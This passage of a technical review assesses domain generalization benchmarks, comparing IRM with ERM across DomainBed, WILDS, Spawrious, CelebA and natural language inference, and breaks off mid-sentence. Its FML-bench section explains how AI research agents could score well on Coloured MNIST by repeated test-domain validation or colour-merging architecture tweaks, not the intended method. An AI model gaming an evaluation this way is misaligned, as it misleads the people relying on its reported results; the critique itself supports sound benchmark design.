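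Another idea, from Krueger and colleagues, is to tune a method on all the domains of a different dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this works only if the two datasets are related. It is also harder for IRMv1, because the right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the loss.

### Leaks through pretraining and test data

Even under a strict selection rule, information about the test domain can reach the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways this can happen.

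The first leak is through pretraining. On natural images, DomainBed starts from a network already trained to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet. If the test domain also consists of photographs, the network may do well there because of ImageNet rather than anything it learned from the training domains. To check this, Yu and colleagues compared training only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50, which depends heavily on the pretrained features, with training the whole network, which makes more use of the training domains.

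| Test data | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | With labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | With labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average | With labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Training the whole network added 31 points on sketches, which look least like ImageNet, but nothing on photographs. Yu and colleagues recommend *self-supervised* pretraining, which uses images without their labels, or no pretraining.

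The experiment shows convincingly that pretrained features account for much of the performance on photographs. It is weaker evidence that self-supervised pretraining removes the leak, because MoCo-v2 was also trained on ImageNet's photographs. Features learned without labels may also need more adjustment before a single layer can classify with them, and this too would make training the whole network look better.

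The second leak occurs when researchers use test data to select hyperparameters. Even if they follow DomainBed's rules, they can narrow the range beforehand to values they know do well on the test domain. Yu and colleagues propose scoring each trained model on several test domains, so that one combination of settings must suit all of them. Suppose settings A score 62% in one domain and 46% in another, while settings B score 60% and 48%. A researcher who tunes for each domain separately can report 62% and 48%, an average of 55%, while one who must use the same settings for both gets an average of 54%.

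They measured the leak as the difference in accuracy between selecting on test data and selecting on training domains. They used DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of photographs with six kinds of background or setting. With one test domain, the leak ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points across four groups of domains. It was 35% to 79% smaller with three test domains.

These leaks are tiny next to the 55 points that tuning on test data added to IRM's accuracy in the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST. More test domains would not help there, because if colour were misleading in all of them, tuning for all of them together would still select the model that relies on the digit rather than the colour.

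### Rankings under the revised protocol

Yu and colleagues then tested ten methods on five natural-image datasets, using self-supervised pretraining and training-domain validation. They used two test domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++, and one on the other three datasets, which have only four domains each. The table gives average accuracy, with each method's rank among the ten in brackets. SWAD averages a network's weights during training to reach a flat minimum, and RSC is related to dropout.

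| Method | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |
| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| IRM | 67.5% (9) | 65.5% (7) | 71.6% (7) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |

Under the new protocol, IRM trails ERM by 0.2 points, down from 2.1. Two thirds of the old gap came from DomainNet, where IRM had trailed by seven points and is now almost level with ERM. Less leakage is one possible reason. Yu and colleagues also trained on DomainNet for 15,000 steps, because the training loss had not converged after DomainBed's 5,000. IRM's earlier result on DomainNet may therefore have been poor partly because training stopped too early.

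They also changed the learning-rate schedule and the number of random trials, and took most of the old scores from DomainBed's public leaderboard, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the leaks. The middle ranks on the new ResNet-50 leaderboard also mean little, because the methods in sixth and ninth place are half a point apart.

Yu and colleagues also report that the new rankings agree better with those of networks trained from scratch, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.26 for supervised pretraining. With only ten methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

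### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The pretraining problem is harder to avoid with newer models. CLIP learned to match images with their captions from a very large web dataset, which probably includes clip art, sketches and paintings like those in the benchmarks. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how CLIP would perform on domains missing from its training data. They trained it to forget DomainNet by making its features for those images indistinguishable from its features for random noise. Its average accuracy on DomainNet's six domains fell from 51.8% to 42.2%. Its accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, so some of the loss on DomainNet came from general damage to the model.

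In a second experiment, they trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on the same 33 datasets. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, by their measure, the less the extra training helped (correlation −0.76). Both results are consistent with CLIP scoring well because the benchmark images resemble its training data, but neither experiment measured how many benchmark images, or images like them, were in its training set. When IRM is applied to such a model, a good score on a "held-out" style is therefore little evidence of what the penalty achieved.

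ERM has usually scored slightly higher than IRM when researchers have run both on PACS. Its lead was 1.3 points in DomainBed under training-domain validation, 0.6 and 1.1 points in the new runs by Yu and colleagues, and 1.2 points in Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments. Each lead is about as large as its uncertainty, though ERM was ahead in all four comparisons. These comparisons do not establish whether PACS contains a shortcut that an invariance penalty could remove.

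Newer comparisons often leave IRM out. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists 83.8% for ERM and 85.5% for Fishr on PACS with ResNet-50, but its main comparison has no IRM result. The paper describes the older figures as "reported baselines", so some may come from earlier papers rather than new runs. In the same comparison, replacing ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer raised ERM to 86.2%, a larger gain than switching from ERM to Fishr gave.

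DomainBed's general finding partly holds for models that combine video, sound, text or sensor readings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods, including ERM but not IRM, on six datasets, training 7,402 networks and using training-domain validation throughout. In sentiment analysis, the best method beat ERM by only one percentage point, 66.6% to 65.6%.

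Some of their results show larger gains over ERM than the marginal ones they describe. The best method scored 78.2% at diagnosing faults in electric motors, where ERM scored 69.9%. At recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, the best score was 64.9% and ERM's was 59.8%. But the ranking of methods changed between tasks, and the method that won on kitchen activities came last on motor faults, below ERM. Someone with a new task would therefore still not know which method to choose.

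### Coloured MNIST as a task for AI research agents

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST to help score AI agents that do machine-learning research. Six agents, all using the language model GPT-5.4, made three attempts at each of 18 research tasks. An agent proposes a change to the code, sees the resulting validation score and uses it to decide what to try next. After 100 validation runs, the benchmark tests the version with the best validation score once, on data that the agent has never seen.

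On Coloured MNIST, the agents started from ERM, which had 28.7% accuracy in the reversed domain. Their final accuracy, averaged over three attempts, ranged from 35% to 53%. The best single attempt reached 74.1%, close to the 75% limit for a model that ignores colour.

The significance of this result depends on where the validation images came from, which Zou and colleagues do not state. Their figures suggest that the images came from the reversed domain itself. For an agent called AIRA, the gap between validation and test improvement averaged 0.7 points over nine tasks, including this one. Even if Coloured MNIST accounted for the whole gap, the gap there would be 6.7 points. AIRA's test accuracy on the task rose by 16.5 points on average, so its validation accuracy must still have risen by about ten points. Such a rise is hardly possible on images from the training domains, because ERM already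 comes close to the 85% accuracy that colour allows.

If this inference is right, the benchmark uses a looser form of test-domain validation than DomainBed does. The test images are new, but the agent has had up to 100 scores from the same domain, while DomainBed allows 20. The agent can also adjust each attempt based on the last score, whereas DomainBed draws its settings at random. An agent could then learn by trial and error that colour is a misleading cue, without any method for inferring this from the training environments.

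It is also easy to score well without an invariance penalty. A network that merges the colour channels in its first layer passes only a greyscale digit to the later layers, and would reach about 73%. The task instructions in an earlier version, *FML-bench* (2025), allowed changes to the network if they were fair to the original architecture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had ruled out building this much prior knowledge into a method on artificial datasets, because everyone knows in advance which feature will generalise. A network that learned to reverse the colour cue could do even better.

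A stricter version of the task would give the agent validation scores only from the training domains and test the final model at several flip rates, including some at which predicting from reversed colour fails. The agent would then need its own selection rule, because selecting by validation score alone would favour a model that relies on colour.

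## Whether natural image benchmarks test for spurious correlations

ERM and IRM score about the same on PACS, VLCS and most other natural datasets. This would be strong evidence against IRM if relying on shortcuts lowered accuracy on the test images. Otherwise, two methods can tie even when only one has removed a shortcut. For example, if the Coloured MNIST test environment had a colour flip rate of 0.25 instead of 0.9, a model that used only colour and a model that used only the digit would both be 75% accurate. At a flip rate of 0.15, the colour model would be ten percentage points more accurate.

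If IRM and ERM perform equally well on natural images, IRM may have failed to remove a shortcut, ERM may never have relied on one, or the shortcut may still have worked in the test domain. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what changes between the training and test domains.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (2022), by Ye and colleagues, separates two kinds of change. Let $z$ stand for the features of an image that do not determine its label, such as the background or the drawing style. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. The two measures are

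$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

$S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $T$ contains those that occur in both. The first measure, *diversity shift*, is large when test images have styles or backgrounds that were absent from training. The second, *correlation shift*, is large when styles or backgrounds seen in training go with different labels in the test images. Both range from 0 to 1.

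Coloured MNIST is a pure case of correlation shift. Half the images are red and half are green in both the training and test sets, so the diversity shift is zero. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images and in 10% of the test images, which gives a correlation shift of 0.75.

PACS is close to the opposite case. If drawing style were the only feature in $z$ and sketches were the test domain, no style would appear in both the training and test data, so the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0. Real features overlap more, since cartoons and sketches both have outlines, but nothing in the design of PACS makes a shortcut learned in training predict the wrong class in the test domain.

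It is less clear whether VLCS tests for spurious correlations. All four of its collections contain photographs, so their features overlap, and the link between object and scene can differ between collections. For example, dogs might be mostly indoors in one and mostly outdoors in another. But nobody designed the dataset to make such links reverse. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) compared PACS, VLCS and other datasets on similar axes, and counted it as a merit if the labelling rule hardly changed between domains. A dataset that meets this criterion may still contain a shortcut that reverses, but the criterion does not require one.

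The same uncertainty applies to WILDS, whose ten datasets come from real applications and include tissue slides, satellite images and online comments. In Camelyon17, the training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) mentions the staining of slides as a possible shortcut. A classifier could lose accuracy at the new hospital for either of two reasons, and the size of the drop does not show which. The new hospital's stains may look unfamiliar, which is diversity shift, or a stain that went with tumours in training may now go with healthy tissue, which is correlation shift.

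IRM penalises reliance on correlations that vary between training environments, which does not directly prepare a model for a style it has never seen. *OoD-Bench* measured these two problems separately, as correlation shift and diversity shift. Most of its datasets showed mainly one kind of shift, and most methods did not do equally well on both groups. An average score over PACS, VLCS and Coloured MNIST therefore mixes two different abilities.

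### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence about natural shifts comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which plotted many models' accuracy on data like their training data against their accuracy on shifted data. The points lay close to a rising line for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. This pattern held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times, but it was weaker for Camelyon17 and some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10.

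Researchers usually draw these plots on a *probit* scale, which replaces each accuracy with the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, which would otherwise be bunched together.

If a shortcut reverses at test time, models with higher training accuracy should have lower test accuracy. Coloured MNIST models that follow colour on a share $t$ of the images and the digit on the rest have an accuracy of $75 + 10t$ per cent on the training environments and $75 - 65t$ per cent on the test environment, where the flip rate is 0.9. As $t$ increases, test accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each point that training accuracy rises.

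The rising line may mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, so the best way to do well on new data is to do well on ordinary data. Or it may mean that shortcuts are common, but the benchmarks lack the shifts that would make them harmful.

### What a test set needs in order to reveal a shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second reading. It calls a benchmark *misspecified* if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on its test set. In a well-specified benchmark, a model that ignores spurious correlations does better than one that uses them.

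An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states that, in the test set, the shortcut's link to the label must either reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise. A two-feature version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' model shows how such a condition arises.

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal frequency. The invariant feature is $y$ plus normal noise of variance 1, everywhere. The shortcut has the same form in training, but at test time it is $my$ plus noise with standard deviation $s$. A model adds the two features, with weight 1 on the invariant feature and $t$ on the shortcut, and answers with the sign of the sum. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function, its accuracies are

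$$\text{training: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+t}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right), \qquad \text{test: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+mt}{\sqrt{1+s^2t^2}}\right).$$

ERM chooses $t = 1$ and reaches 92.1% in training. The invariant model has $t = 0$ and scores 84.1% in both places. ERM does worse at test time exactly when

$$1 + m < \sqrt{1+s^2}.$$

If the noise stays the same ($s = 1$), the shortcut must fall below 41% of its training strength:

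| Strength of the shortcut at test time ($m$) | ERM, test accuracy | Invariant model, test accuracy | Effect on test accuracy of raising $t$ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% | Rises throughout |
| 0.75 | 89.2% | 84.1% | Rises, then falls slightly |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% | Rises, then falls |
| 0.25 | 81.2% | 84.1% | Rises slightly, then falls |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% | Falls throughout |
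| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% | Falls throughout |

Training accuracy rises with $t$ throughout this range, so the last column also shows how the two accuracies are related. When $m = 1$, they rise together, as in accuracy on the line. When $m$ is zero or negative, one rises as the other falls. When $m$ is between 0 and 1, there is no single trend.

ERM can thus remain the better choice even when the shortcut loses half its strength, and near $m = 0.41$ a perfect invariant model only ties with it. But the shortcut can lower ERM's accuracy without reversing. If the shortcut's noise doubles while $m$ stays at 1, ERM's accuracy falls to 81.4%.

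Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. In a later study by Salaudeen and other co-authors, the correlation between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on the held-out domain was 0.81 for PACS, 0.89 for Terra Incognita and 0.95 for VLCS. The 2025 audit also lists a few well-specified datasets and suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly break a link. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the researchers also advise against averaging results over datasets, because the average can hide the few that matter.

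A test domain that reverses a spurious correlation is no challenge if the training domains already include the reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a fourth domain to DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST. When the added domain had a colour flip rate of 0.3, the baselines still failed badly in the reversed domain. When the rate was 0.8, their accuracy there was much closer to their accuracy in the other domains. With training rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, colour matches the label in only 63% of the pooled images, so even ERM does better by using the digit.

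### What the line can and cannot prove

A benchmark can contain harmful shortcuts even when test accuracy plotted against training accuracy forms a rising line, because the slope depends on how the models differ. Suppose every Coloured MNIST model follows colour on half the images and the digit on the rest, and the models differ only in how well they read digits, from 60% to 75% accuracy. Training accuracy runs from 72.5% to 80%, and test accuracy at a flip rate of 0.9 runs from 35% to 42.5%. The points form a perfect rising line, although relying on colour lowers the best model's test accuracy by more than 30 points. Exposing the shortcut requires comparing models that use it to different degrees.

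In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that on several real datasets, models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. They warn that studies which select models by accuracy on familiar data will overlook the models that do best on shifted data in these cases, and so miss the pattern. Training-domain validation, the usual rule in DomainBed, selects models this way.

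If models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy on shifted data, that does not prove they rely on a shortcut either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels together with many nuisance features can be enough to produce this pattern. A model that memorises wrong labels may do so by putting weight on irrelevant features, which can reduce accuracy more once the data shift. Coloured MNIST also has substantial label noise, with a quarter of its labels flipped.

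### Searching for the examples where the pattern breaks

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy on a whole test set, yet do worse on a particular group of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a procedure for finding such groups, OODSelect, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. The models for the image datasets ranged from small convolutional networks to vision transformers.

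The search gives every test example a selection weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector of weights $\mathbf{s}$ to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{\,\mathbf{s}}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \|\mathbf{s}\|_1\big)^2.$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between probit accuracy on familiar data and probit accuracy on the selected examples. The second keeps the number of selected examples close to a target $S$. The $\lambda$ here is unrelated to IRM's penalty weight. The researchers repeated the search for many values of $S$ and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table also gives that subset's rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outlying models.

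| Test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset found | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (text) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
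| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

A search over thousands of examples will always find some subset that looks unusual, so the researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations. They also searched and checked with different families of architectures, for instance searching with ResNets and checking with other networks. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation. Subsets of different sizes, each found by a separate search, overlapped more than expected by chance.

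A person can make sense of some of the subsets. In Terra Incognita, the search tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, and to leave out bobcats in the centre of a daylight picture. In the chest X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The subset and the full set had almost the same share of X-rays with no abnormal finding (39% and 38%), so a different mix of classes does not explain the result.

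The evidence is weaker than the subset sizes suggest. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive for PACS and hospital 5, so a few extreme models may account for the negative value in each case. They also warn that the PACS selection may be too small or noisy to be informative.

The size of a subset on which better models do worse is also a poor guide to how much harm a shortcut does. Suppose that, in a test set of 1,000 images, models with higher overall accuracy do worse on 100 images and better on 300, and every model is right on the other 600. Combining the 100 harmful images with the 600 easy ones gives a subset of 700 on which accuracy still falls as models improve, because every model gets the easy images right. That subset covers 70% of the test set, but its trend comes entirely from the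 100 harmful images, which are 10% of the test set.

Mislabelled images could produce the same effect. If a healthy chest is labelled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to call it healthy and be marked wrong. To rule out general difficulty, including label noise, the researchers looked at the most misclassified examples and found correlations near zero. But an image that nearly every model gets wrong cannot separate good models from bad ones, so we would expect a correlation near zero whatever the cause. Relabelling a sample of the selected images by hand would be a better check.

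The search results differ between PACS and VLCS, the two datasets that matter most in comparisons of IRM and ERM. In PACS sketches, the search found hardly any sign of a harmful shortcut, which fits the view of PACS as a test of diversity shift. In VLCS, it found a falling trend in almost a third of the LabelMe images by both measures, though with standard errors of about 0.15. A method that removed the shortcut responsible might do better on those images and worse on the others, resulting in a tie on average.

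### The case for ERM as the default

If harmful shifts are rare, a method that gives up useful correlations to guard against them is not worth using. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with a simulated regression on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model that used all the features predicted better when the non-causal features kept the same relationship to the target at test time, but the causal model did better when that relationship reversed. The paper adds that such relationships changed very little in the real datasets that Nastl and Hardt examined in an earlier study of causal predictors.

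In the two-feature model above, ERM is 8.0 points more accurate than the invariant model when there is no shift, and 34.1 points less accurate when the shortcut reverses completely. ERM therefore has the higher average accuracy unless reversals occur in more than about 19% of deployments. This rough comparison is biased towards IRM because it assumes that training finds the invariant model, which IRMv1 often fails to do.

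Pretraining may make benchmark shifts milder still, and when the pretrained features already handle a shift, ERM and IRM perform similarly. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) split the DomainBed images by how well a pretrained model already matched each image to the text of its class name. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method struggled on the rest. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) likewise attributes much of CLIP's success on unusual image styles to similar images in its training data.

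However, benchmarks cannot show how often reversals happen, because they are not a random sample of real deployments. Researchers assembled PACS and VLCS from available images. Choosing only datasets without accuracy on the line would bias the sample in the other direction. Those datasets can show whether a method copes with a harmful shortcut, but not how likely a user is to encounter one.

Sometimes a model's intended use guarantees that the harmful shift will occur. Stanford HAI describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that detects the tube scores well on similar data but fails on undiagnosed patients, whom it is meant to help. Average performance on past data is therefore the wrong standard for such a model, and ERM is the wrong default training method.

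### Benchmarks with a known shortcut

One way to get a clear answer is to build the shortcut into realistic images. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) does this with images of dogs, where the breed is the label and the background is the shortcut. The researchers generated the images with a text-to-image model, so they could choose how many images showed each breed on each background. Each version of the benchmark has three levels of difficulty.

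In the *one-to-one* version, each breed has its own typical background in training, much as each label has its own typical colour in Coloured MNIST. In the *many-to-many* version, groups of breeds go with groups of backgrounds. Suppose that in training two breeds appear only in deserts and jungles and two others only in snow and on mountains, and that the groups swap backgrounds at test time. The background then narrows the answer to two breeds, so a model that uses only the background is right half the time in training and never at test time. A model that also uses some of the dog's features can be accurate in training and still pick from the wrong pair at test time.

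None of the methods that Lynch and colleagues tested exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version of Spawrious, even with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, and the errors showed that the models relied on backgrounds. Spawrious therefore leaves room for improvement, which PACS may not. It is still artificial, because its designers chose the strength of the link between class and background, and its synthetic images may contain regularities that photographs do not.

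CelebA allows a similar construction with real photographs. The BLOC-IRM experiments used smiling as the label and hair colour as the shortcut. Hair is harder to recolour than a digit, so the natural way to set the correlation is to choose which photographs enter each environment. For a 90% match in 1,000 portraits, one could take 450 smiling blond people, 450 unsmiling dark-haired people and 50 people from each of the other two combinations. Reversing the proportions gives a test environment in which the shortcut usually predicts the wrong label.

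Controlling the correlation between hair colour and smiling in each environment also changes other correlations. CelebA contains very few blond men, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* points out, so an environment with more blond people among the smiling faces also has more women among them. Gender becomes a second shortcut that reverses together with hair colour, and test accuracy cannot show which of the two a model used. The number of images with rare combinations of attributes also limits how large an environment can be.

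Models may not use a shortcut even when a benchmark contains one. ERM's accuracy gap on these CelebA environments was about 11 points, compared with 91 on Coloured MNIST, so it relied only a little on hair colour and IRM had little to correct. A more common CelebA task makes blond hair the label and gender the shortcut. Results on the two tasks are not comparable, although both are called CelebA.

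*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) beat ERM by 49.5 points on a CelebA task, by 38.9 on Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, and by 6.6 on a version of Coloured MNIST. Its method had access to a few unlabelled images from the test domain, which IRM does not, so the gains are not evidence about IRM. They do show that the shortcuts in these tests greatly reduce ERM's performance, which nobody has shown for PACS.

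*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that methods may also tie because a benchmark contains a harmful shortcut that no current method can isolate. Its theory suggests that a shortcut is easier to remove when it is simple and changes strongly, as in Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, than when the changes are subtle and spread over many features, as in DomainBed's natural datasets. The paper's Coloured MNIST experiment also shows that a well-known benchmark can be undemanding. With 2,000 training images, IRM scored 91.0% and ERM 90.0%, compared with 93.0% for a model without colour.

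Newer benchmarks test for shortcuts that nobody deliberately added to the data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning two such models on examples of many different shortcuts raised their accuracy on types of shortcut absent from the training examples, but lowered it on ordinary questions. Averaging accuracy over both kinds of question could again have shown little change.

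In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that even among benchmarks designed for spurious correlations, the best methods on one often did poorly on another. They also found that some of these benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise practitioners to choose the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

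## Tests on text with constructed and natural environments

Text datasets contain many known shortcuts, and researchers can add others by inserting words. IRM's results on text range from large gains over ERM to small losses, and they depend heavily on how researchers built the environments.

### Natural language inference in three steps

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models can use shortcuts in the standard datasets, where hypotheses with negation words are more often contradictions and hypotheses that share many words with the premise are more often entailed. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRMv1 on this task in three increasingly realistic settings.

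The first test used artificial data and an artificial shortcut. The premise and hypothesis were single letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if they matched. The researchers flipped about a quarter of the training labels and added a letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test time. ERM had 85.3% accuracy in training and 0% at test time, while IRM had 75.4% and 100%, as the theory predicts.

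The second setting used real sentences with an artificial shortcut. The researchers put one of three markers at the start of each hypothesis in SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 training pairs. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, and tested it with markers of varying reliability:

| Training | Marker right 80% of the time | Marker right 33% of the time | Marker always wrong |
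|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRMv1 | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| ERM without markers | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

When the marker was always wrong, IRM recovered 4.3 of the 9.8 points that ERM had lost by relying on the marker. ERM lost much less than in the letter task because the researchers added no label noise. The sentences alone predict the label with about 90% accuracy, compared with only 80% for the marker, so training with ERM favours the sentences.

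In the third setting, both the sentences and the shortcuts were natural. Dranker and colleagues built the environments using a *biased model*, which was given only the shortcut, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They called an example aligned if this model was confidently right, misaligned if it was confidently wrong, and unbiased if its output was close to guessing. Among the biased examples, 70% were aligned in one training environment and 90% in the other. The table gives results over five random seeds. It reports accuracy for the hypothesis shortcut and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the word-overlap shortcut, which was tested on a second dataset, MNLI.

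| Shortcut | Method | Aligned | Unbiased | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | ERM | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 84.5 ± 0.6 | 62.6 ± 1.2 |
| | IRMv1 | 91.4 ± 2.9 | 82.6 ± 1.3 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Word overlap | ERM | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 62.7 ± 2.0 |
| | IRMv1 | 95.4 ± 1.1 | 83.8 ± 0.5 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

IRM gained 2.5 and 1.5 points on the misaligned examples, about as much as its results varied between seeds. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the shortcut, because human annotators also disagreed more often about the misaligned SNLI examples. For the word-overlap shortcut, IRM improved on entailed pairs with little overlap but got slightly worse on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, which are the usual example of this shortcut's harm.

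The gains did not extend to two challenge sets built by other researchers. IRM performed about as well as ERM on one and worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts in those sets differ from the ones their own environments exposed.

They also varied the share of examples that contained the shortcut, the shortcut's strength and the amount of data. IRM's advantage shrank or disappeared as any of these fell. With natural shortcuts and little data, ERM outperformed IRM. For word overlap, IRM outperformed ERM only with the largest training set. Some IRM runs on these smaller datasets had near-chance accuracy. A researcher can discard such runs without test data, because they also fail on the training environments.

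### An invariant objective for language models

*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) trains the language model itself for invariance, adapting IRM games to the task of predicting a missing word. The body of the model serves as $\phi$, and the environments' output heads take turns as before. The only change is that every turn also updates $\phi$, which proved more stable than updating it occasionally. The baselines were ERM and an ensemble with the same heads, all updated on every batch. Across all experiments, the invariant model had an estimated 74% chance of beating ERM with the same hyperparameters, and a 63% chance of beating the ensemble.

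In one test, the environments were clean Wikipedia articles and Wikipedia pages full of HTML code, and the test set was clean text. Performance was measured by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives the correct words higher probability. The invariant objective lowered perplexity from 4.71 to 4.43 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and from 3.93 to 3.66 for RoBERTa, a related model. The ensemble scored 4.66 with DistilBERT and 3.79 with RoBERTa.

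In another test, one environment contained ordinary text and the other contained text with its gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she". If the two are the same size, the link between gender and context cancels out in the pooled data, and ERM can avoid learning it. The test is harder when the swapped environment is small. Peyrard and colleagues hid gendered words and measured how strongly the model's predictions favoured one gender, on a scale from 0 (equal probabilities) to 1 (certainty). A score of 0.3 corresponds to probabilities of about 81% for one gender and 19% for the other.

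| Model | Size of swapped environment relative to the other | ERM | Ensemble | Invariant objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 25% | 0.372 | 0.322 | 0.309 |
| | 100% | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.309 |
| RoBERTa | 25% | 0.317 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| | 100% | 0.259 | 0.271 | 0.267 |

They conclude that the method no longer needs balanced data. The DistilBERT results support this, because the invariant objective did as well with the small swapped environment as ERM did with the balanced one. The RoBERTa results do not support it, and with that model the ensemble did just as well without the competition between heads.

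The gains were less clear when the environments were natural sources such as patents, books and web forums. DistilBERT's perplexity fell only from 31.5 to 30.3 on unseen sources, but from 26.0 to 20.3 on the training sources. Removing a shortcut normally makes predictions on the training sources worse, so something else probably caused much of the improvement there. The ensemble alone reached 22.3 on those sources.

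### Three causal routes to a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues reported much larger gains in 2026. They asked whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut becomes linked to the label, and built three kinds of link:

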